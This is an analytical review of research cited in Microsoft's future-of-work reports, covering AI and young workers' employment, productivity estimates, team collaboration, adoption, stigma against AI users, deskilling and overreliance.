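The older comparison has weakened since the economists improved how they match job titles to exposure scores and filled in some missing titles. With the original rules for including firms, the estimate for the most exposed group is now a fall of 5.3 log points and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.26). With looser rules, the fall is 6.8 log points and is significant. The second most exposed group still shows a fall of 12.8 log points under the original rules. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in their summary of the new version, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that these estimates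 have become more sensitive to such choices. Microsoft's figures of 13% and 16% are therefore no longer current estimates.

### Is AI the cause?

Of the alternative explanations, accounting for education weakens the findings most. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, might have hurt young graduates in particular. Across occupations, young workers' employment in the most exposed group fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates reduces the gap to 9 points, which is only marginally significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that this adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since LLMs are good at the written, formal knowledge that schools teach. Their argument is reasonable, but the data aren't enough to determine which interpretation is right.

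Timing is another difficulty. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), by Frank and colleagues, reports that the decline began too early for ChatGPT to have started it. In November 2025 the Stanford economists wrote that exposure had not meaningfully predicted young workers' employment before LLMs spread. Their 2026 version does show differences before ChatGPT, with the most exposed occupations gaining about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020. Those occupations have since lost about 30 points. Roughly 13 of the points lost reversed the pandemic boom, and that reversal doesn't explain the other 17.

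Higher interest rates look like a weaker explanation. Critics raised it often enough that the economists responded in February 2026 with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). In the August data, adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the gap. But their measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss effects on office work.

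Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles, found that AI exposure no longer predicted the fall in junior hiring once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same analysis on payroll data, AI exposure still predicted the fall and remote work mostly did not.

Other details fit AI better as an explanation. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than more departures, and experienced workers in the same occupations show nothing comparable. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. A general hiring slump would also hurt newcomers most, but its effects wouldn't obviously be concentrated in those occupations. Two studies in the 2025 edition, from the US and the UK, also found that junior hiring slowed in exposed occupations after firms adopted AI. Firms that adopt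 AI may differ from others in ways that affect hiring, so these studies support the AI explanation but don't prove it.

The size of the gap may be particular to ADP's customers, which are larger than typical US firms. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of the most exposed young workers fell behind that of the least exposed by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data. The gap was only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a national household survey, and that estimate's margin of error includes zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the gap exceeds 20 points in both. They disagree most on education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. Tucker at the Census Bureau found a similar pattern by age and industry in government records. Together, these sources are good evidence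 that young people are struggling to enter exposed office jobs, but not that AI has reduced young Americans' employment in such jobs by 19%.

### Growth and the J-curve

The 2024 edition also has a slide on AI's effect on the whole economy, with estimates that are strikingly small for a report from a company that sells AI. Acemoglu calculated that generative AI would raise total factor productivity, the efficiency with which an economy combines labor and capital, by 0.71% within ten years, or about 0.07% a year. Butler and colleagues call this "growth" without specifying that it is productivity growth. Deming and colleagues, using newer survey data, estimated 0.2% to 1.4%.

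Such calculations multiply two quantities:

gain ≈ share of the economy's costs in tasks AI takes on × average saving on those tasks

If AI took on tasks that account for 5% of costs and made them 15% cheaper, the gain would be 0.75%. Even large savings on individual tasks add up to little if firms use AI for few of them. The share of costs affected also depends on what AI can do and when using it is worth the cost. The estimates in the 2024 edition drew on studies from 2023 and 2024, and models have improved a great deal since.

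Butler and colleagues point out a deeper limitation of the calculations, which assume that jobs stay divided into the same tasks and that no new jobs appear. A firm that redesigns its work around AI might gain much more than the sum of the savings on its old tasks. The 2025 edition adds a theoretical argument by Demirer and colleagues. If AI can do the steps before and after a task, they argue, a firm may give it the whole chain, even if a person would do that task better, because passing work back and forth takes time and effort. A small improvement in AI could then cause a large reorganization, and productivity would rise in jumps.

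The "J-curve", an idea from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' earlier work on technology, may explain why gains could take years to appear. Firms adopting a major technology first spend time and money on training, new processes and reorganization. Official statistics count these hours and costs but largely miss the value of what the firms build, so measured productivity can stagnate or dip before it rises. The 2024 edition notes that past technologies took decades to produce gains and concludes that it is too early to observe AI's long-term effects.

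Given the history, this is a fair warning against reading too much into weak early statistics. But a technology that never raises productivity would produce the same early statistics, so weak productivity today isn't evidence of a later boom. Economists could test the idea by measuring how much firms spend on retraining and redesigning work, then checking whether the firms that spent most become more productive.

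## Studies of teams, organizations and workers' experience

### Meetings and open-source projects in 2024

Some of the 2024 edition's evidence on how people work together came from meetings. Butler and colleagues reported that Copilot can make meetings more efficient, so that people need less time and fewer follow-ups. It can also make meetings more useful for working together, so people may hold more or longer ones. Meeting length is therefore a poor measure of whether Copilot helps. The Microsoft 365 Copilot trial later found no significant change in meeting time, which could mean that Copilot had no effect on meetings or that the two effects cancelled out.

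The edition also cites research by Hoffman and colleagues on maintainers, the programmers who run open-source projects. Those who received GitHub Copilot for free shifted from project management towards coding, compared with similar maintainers who did not have it. Whether this is good for a project depends on which management work they dropped. The project probably lost little if Copilot let them fix problems without waiting for someone else, but it may run short of maintainers later if they spent less time helping newcomers.

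The title of that slide mentions "improved collaboration", but the evidence for it is thin. Yeverechayu and colleagues found that contributions rose by 33–37% in projects written in Python, which GitHub Copilot supported, relative to projects in a language it did not support. Maintenance work, such as debugging, increased relative to new development. Butler and colleagues suggest that Copilot may be particularly useful for collaboration within existing code, but a programmer can debug someone else's code without communicating with them.

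### Do teams gain less than individuals?

The 2025 edition has a chapter called "AI for Teamwork". Butler and colleagues open it by claiming that AI has raised productivity more for individuals than for teams. Microsoft went further in its April 2026 blog post, stating, without naming a study, that people who use AI as a team "often underperform, even relative to an individual using AI".

The main experiment behind the chapter's claim took place at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, randomly assigned professionals to work alone or with a colleague, and with or without AI. The published version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* covers 791 people, who worked on real problems in product innovation. The design has four groups, and a letter can stand for the average performance of each:

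| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | A | B |
| Two people | C | D |

Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that B matched C, meaning that one person with AI did as well as a pair without it. The two claims from Microsoft concern other comparisons:

2025 edition: D − C < B − A
Blog post: D < B

Both claims depend on how well pairs perform with AI, so the match between individuals with AI and pairs without it can't establish either. One claim can also be true without the other. Suppose an individual scores 50 points without AI and 60 with it, while a pair scores 60 without AI and 65 with it. AI then adds 10 points for an individual and only 5 for a pair, but the pair with AI still does best.

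Butler and colleagues call this a "laboratory task", while Dell'Acqua and colleagues call it a field experiment. It has features of both. The participants were the company's own professionals working on its real problems, but the researchers paired them at random. Such pairs lack the habits of long-standing teams, so the result is weak evidence of what AI does for established teams. The slide's other two sources for the claim, by Schmutz and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, discuss existing research and are not experiments.

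Two other experiments are better evidence that AI can make a team worse. In one, which a researcher who worked on it described in an interview on Dropbox's blog, teams played a video game. After six rounds, the researchers replaced one person in some teams with an AI agent that played better than 97% of people. Those teams' scores fell at first, then recovered as the humans adapted. The researcher pointed out that a new human teammate also causes some disruption, so part of the fall may have come from changing the team at all.

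In the other experiment, which Butler and colleagues cite in their chapter on thinking, Bangerl and colleagues gave groups an LLM to help them come up with ideas. The groups produced about as many ideas as before but developed them significantly less, and they continued to develop ideas less when they worked without the LLM. Neither experiment compared a team using AI with one person using AI, so the blog post's claim still lacks a direct test.

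Company surveys don't fill the gap. ITPro's *AI is boosting personal productivity but slowing down teams* reports that Atlassian, which sells software for teamwork, found that 96% of companies had seen no "dramatic improvements" in efficiency, innovation or quality of work. That 96% would include companies with modest improvements. The figure is a reason to doubt claims that AI has transformed organizations, but it isn't evidence that AI slowed anyone down.

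### Helping a team with its process

Butler and colleagues suggest that teams may gain less because developers train LLMs mostly to answer one person's request. In a group, a useful contribution also depends on timing, who has not yet spoken, and whether people have understood each other. A team's goals are more complex than an individual's, and its members may disagree about them.

One remedy is to build AI that supports a particular step in a team's work. Chiang and colleagues had an LLM play devil's advocate in groups making decisions with another AI system's help. The groups became significantly better at judging when to rely on that system's advice. This is promising because it addresses overreliance in groups, where people with doubts may keep quiet once the others agree.

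Alsobay and colleagues tested an AI facilitator on a task in which each participant held different information and the group had to pool it to decide well. Groups with the facilitator scored 22% higher on a measure of information sharing than groups without one, and participants liked the facilitator. But neither AI nor human facilitators changed the groups' decisions, so the AI improved the discussion without making groups more productive. Butler and colleagues draw a similar lesson and suggest that tools may need to target the decision itself.

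Other studies show that it is hard for AI to intervene well in meetings. Houtti and colleagues found that people prefer an AI agent to ask before it steps in, but may then explain away what it tells them. In the 2024 edition, Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off in keeping meetings on track. A chart in the corner of the screen did not interrupt anyone, while a direct question could prompt immediate action but risked disrupting the conversation.

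Some of the chapter's strongest evidence is about meetings, though not mainly about AI. Tankelevitch and colleagues ran a large preregistered field experiment that prompted employees to reflect on their meetings' goals. Butler and colleagues report that such reflection can lead to more effective behavior, with "many opportunities for AI assistance". A company could get at least some of this benefit by adding a question to its meeting invitations.

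The advice on running a team that includes AI has less evidence to support it. Butler and colleagues suggest, for example, that making AI advice optional can help people accept it in objective tasks, while high-stakes work may need rules that require its use. For both suggestions, they cite an internal Microsoft study by Cambon and Farach alongside published work. The chapter's forecasts are even looser. AI might lead to much larger, short-lived teams that form around a problem, or to companies with one human employee. These predictions are opposites, so almost any change in team size would fit one of them.

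### Training AI on a team's results

The other remedy is to change how models learn. In standard training, the developer rewards a model for each reply that a user would rate highly. Asking "Who is this report for?" may earn a low rating, because the user wanted a draft and got a question. But the answer could save an hour of rewriting. Wu and colleagues therefore score a reply by what happens later:

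value of a reply = average score of the simulated conversations that follow it

The training method simulates how a conversation could continue after each possible reply, scores the simulated conversations, and teaches the model to prefer replies that lead to higher-scoring conversations. According to the 2025 edition, this raised task success by 18.5% and user satisfaction by 17.6%.

Those figures are for a model working with a single user over several turns, so they don't show how models perform in teams. In a group, each person can change the course of the conversation, and the model has to work out whose satisfaction counts. Nath and colleagues found that standard training methods become unreliable in group conversations. They propose rewarding a model for slowing a group down when members hold conflicting assumptions, so that the group deliberates before going on.

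Real teams produce too few conversations for this kind of training, and few of those conversations end in a result that can be scored. Researchers therefore use LLMs to simulate the human teammates. Rao et al., in work that was still in preparation, found that larger simulated teams take longer to agree and that more diverse ones debate more, as one would expect of human teams. But Chen et al. found in 2024 that even the top models had gaps in their ability to coordinate as a team. Models have improved a lot since then. Still, an AI system that has practised only with simulated teammates may have learned to handle their quirks rather than those of people, and only a trial with human teams could show whether it has.

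### Who gets an organization to use AI

Butler and colleagues argue in the 2025 edition that adoption depends on employees as much as on leaders. People pick up norms about AI from their peers as well as their managers. They experiment more, and share what they find, when they trust their employer. In Teevan, Butler and colleagues' podcast episode about the edition, *Steering AI toward the work future we want*, Butler said that many of the best uses came from employees who worked them out and passed them on, because the tools arrived without a guidebook. Jake Hofman, another editor, saw a downside to this freedom, since some people recklessly give AI agents permission to do anything.

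All of this is plausible, but little of the evidence could show that employees matter "as much as" leaders. The sources include a systematic review of what makes people intend to use AI, rather than what makes them use it, and several advice articles from *Harvard Business Review*. In a case study of the Dutch public sector, Selten and Klievink describe how a data science team might explore AI without support from management or frontline staff, so its ideas are never put into practice. A case study is a good way to find such obstacles, but it can't show how common they are or how much adoption would rise if an organization removed them.

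The surveys mostly questioned executives and managers. IBM asked 2,000 chief executives about their expectations. Chen and Tajdini surveyed managers at US firms and found that support from top management, industry norms and a focus on customers drove adoption. Because the respondents were managers, they may well have overrated the importance of management. The edition also cites Boston Consulting Group and McKinsey, which sell advice on how to adopt AI.

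The Microsoft 365 Copilot trial offers better evidence that the organization matters. Use depended more on a worker's firm than on earlier habits, though the researchers couldn't observe why. According to Lewis Silkin's *2026 work trend index* (2026), a law firm's summary of Microsoft's newer 2026 Work Trend Index, organizational factors such as culture and manager support account for twice as much of the reported impact of AI as individual effort does. That impact is what workers in 10 countries reported in a Microsoft survey, and someone who is happy at work may praise both the manager and the software. This would link the two in the results even if the manager had no effect on what the software achieved.

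According to another slide, giving workers a voice in the design of AI "boosts productivity, satisfaction, and skill growth". Much of the research behind this claim predates generative AI, including a 1951 study of coal mining and a 1939 book about factory workers. The general lesson that new technology works better when its users help shape it has held up well, but the size of the benefit for AI is unknown. A large employer could estimate it by letting workers in randomly chosen offices help design their own AI tools, then comparing those offices with the rest.

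### Being judged for using AI

Employees need to be able to talk about good uses of AI if those uses are to spread among colleagues, but research suggests that doing so can hurt their reputations. In experiments by Reif and colleagues, people who used AI expected others to see them as lazier and less competent, and they were often right. Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing the use of AI can reduce trust. The penalty was smaller when the person judging had experience with AI and a positive attitude towards it. Microsoft's blog post suggests that people may need broad exposure to AI before they can use it openly. That may be so, but people who choose to use AI probably had a better opinion of it to begin with, so exposure may not explain the smaller penalty.

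Gai and colleagues asked reviewers to rate software engineers on identical code. When reviewers believed that an engineer had used AI, they rated men's competence 6% lower and women's 13% lower. Some penalty could be reasonable, because code reveals less about an engineer's skill if AI wrote part of it. That reason applies equally to men and women, so it can't explain the difference.

Other findings on gender seem to conflict with this. Kadoma and colleagues found that people were more likely to suspect male freelancers of using AI, and East Asian freelancers too, and judged them worse as a result. This is compatible with the results for engineers, because suspicion and punishment are separate steps:

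average penalty = chance of suspicion × penalty once suspected

With penalties of 6% for men and 13% for women, men would lose more on average only if reviewers suspected them more than about 2.2 times as often as women. This calculation is only illustrative, because freelancers and engineers work in different settings. Reif and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile, because they found no gender differences across several kinds of occupation. The extra penalty for women may be specific to software, where many people already doubt women's competence, or one of the results might not replicate. Butler and colleagues reasonably conclude that the effect on different groups is unclear.

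### More interesting work, and more of it

Programmers often like how AI changes their work, as many in the *Dear Diary* trial did. But on the podcast, Butler said that some engineers have since come to spend so much of their time on hard, exciting problems that their brains never get a break, which contributes to burnout and overload. Routine work is dull but lets people rest, and a three-week trial is probably too short for them to miss it.

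AI also changes how work is divided. In a Microsoft study of 885 product managers, Ulloa and colleagues found that 12% used generative AI for prototyping and coding, and some said they could now do tasks that used to require an engineer or data scientist. This reduces waiting and gives people more control, but it also gives colleagues fewer occasions to talk. The same may have happened when open-source maintainers shifted from management to coding.

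The 2025 edition includes a useful check on hopes for the "10x developer". Several studies found that software engineers spend only 15% to 25% of their time writing code. Even if AI reduced that time to zero and everything else stayed the same, the most an engineer could gain is:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.25) ≈ 1.33

If a tool that only writes code cut coding time to zero, output would rise by a third for an engineer who spends 25% of the time on code, and by about 18% for one who spends 15%. AI agents that also test, review and plan can reduce the time spent on the rest of the work, but then someone has to supervise them.

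Das Swain and colleagues studied strain among front-office staff. Dealing with rude or aggressive customers raised the workers' mental load, and support from an empathetic AI assistant brought it down almost to the level of a civil exchange. This is a more modest use of AI than replacing the workers or speeding up their calls.

### Lost skills and similar ideas

In 2024, Butler and colleagues warned that generative AI could make people's work more alike even as each person seemed more creative. Suppose ten colleagues each think of five ideas and none overlap, so the group has 50. With an LLM, each person has seven ideas, but five are the same for everyone and only two are unique. Each person now has 40% more ideas, but the group has only 25 different ideas. A manager who looked only at individual output would see an improvement and miss the group's loss.

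The 2025 edition adds experiments on how this happens. Qin and colleagues found that people had fewer original ideas if they used an LLM before thinking for themselves than if they used it afterwards. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, people who had received strategies from an LLM did worse in later rounds without help, and the loss of variety also persisted. These lasting effects were observed only within a laboratory study, and Heigl's systematic review found that long-term and field studies of AI and creativity are still rare.

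The discussion of lost skills changed more between editions. The 2024 slide's title raised the possibility that AI tools might "potentially allow cognitive skills to erode". A year later, Butler and colleagues cited "real-world evidence of AI-induced deskilling" from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues found that clinicians who had used AI to detect polyps during colonoscopies became significantly worse at finding precancerous growths without it after three months.

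The colonoscopy study is a serious warning and the edition's most direct evidence of lost skill. But it was observational, so other changes in those clinics over the same months could have contributed to the decline. The AI also marked suspicious spots in images, a very different task from drafting a report. Someone who lets an LLM write every first draft may lose the ability to write one, but the study doesn't show how quickly that would happen or whether practice would restore the skill.

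Losing skills makes overreliance more dangerous, because people need those skills to notice when AI is wrong. In a Microsoft survey of 1,800 employees by Benzing and colleagues, about two thirds said they trusted AI agents and 60% said they skipped checks for accuracy. The 60% figure does not measure overreliance, because skipping a check is sensible when the stakes are low. To measure overreliance, researchers have to plant errors and count how many of them people accept.

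Some designs seem to protect skills. Buçinca and colleagues had an AI system explain how its recommendation differed from the choice a person would probably have made. People then got better at deciding on their own, and were no less accurate while they had help. Le and colleagues reduced overreliance by presenting evidence for and against each option instead of a recommendation, but users found this harder, and it sometimes overwhelmed beginners. A software company that judges designs by user satisfaction could easily reject those that protect users' skills.

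### Tool or collaborator?

In its blog post, Microsoft claims that the organizations with the biggest gains treat AI as a "collaborative partner", not as a tool added to existing work, but it again names no study. Even if the pattern is real, treating AI as a partner may not cause the gains. Organizations with good managers and curious staff would probably do well with AI whatever they called it, and people may start to think of AI as a partner after they get good results. Interviews with successful users can't separate these explanations, because they take place after both the attitude and the success have developed.

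Two experiments with doctors come closer to testing this. Goh and colleagues gave doctors an LLM to help them diagnose difficult written cases. They did only slightly better than doctors with conventional resources, and worse than the LLM alone. Everett and colleagues then instructed the LLM to compare its view with the doctor's and combine the two. Doctors using this version did significantly better than those with conventional resources, and about as well as the LLM alone.

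Doctors who worked with the LLM did better than those who used ordinary reference materials, but there was no sign that they did better than the LLM alone. One possible reason is that the model tended to agree with the doctor even when instructed to form an independent opinion. The experiment supports designing software that compares two judgments. It didn't test workers' attitudes toward such software, so it gives them no particular reason to think of it as a colleague.

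Comparing AI to a colleague may also limit what people build. Siemon found that people would like AI to fill four team roles that humans already fill: coordinator, creator, perfectionist and doer. Yukita and colleagues argue that working with AI is fundamentally different from working with people, and that designers should plan for the difference. Rebecca Janssen, a Microsoft economist and one of the editors, said on the podcast that "we keep benchmarking against the past" by asking whether AI can do what people already do. She called this a mistake, or perhaps only a first step. An AI system could, for example, read the notes of every meeting in a large company and point out that two teams are working on the same problem, which no human teammate has time to do.
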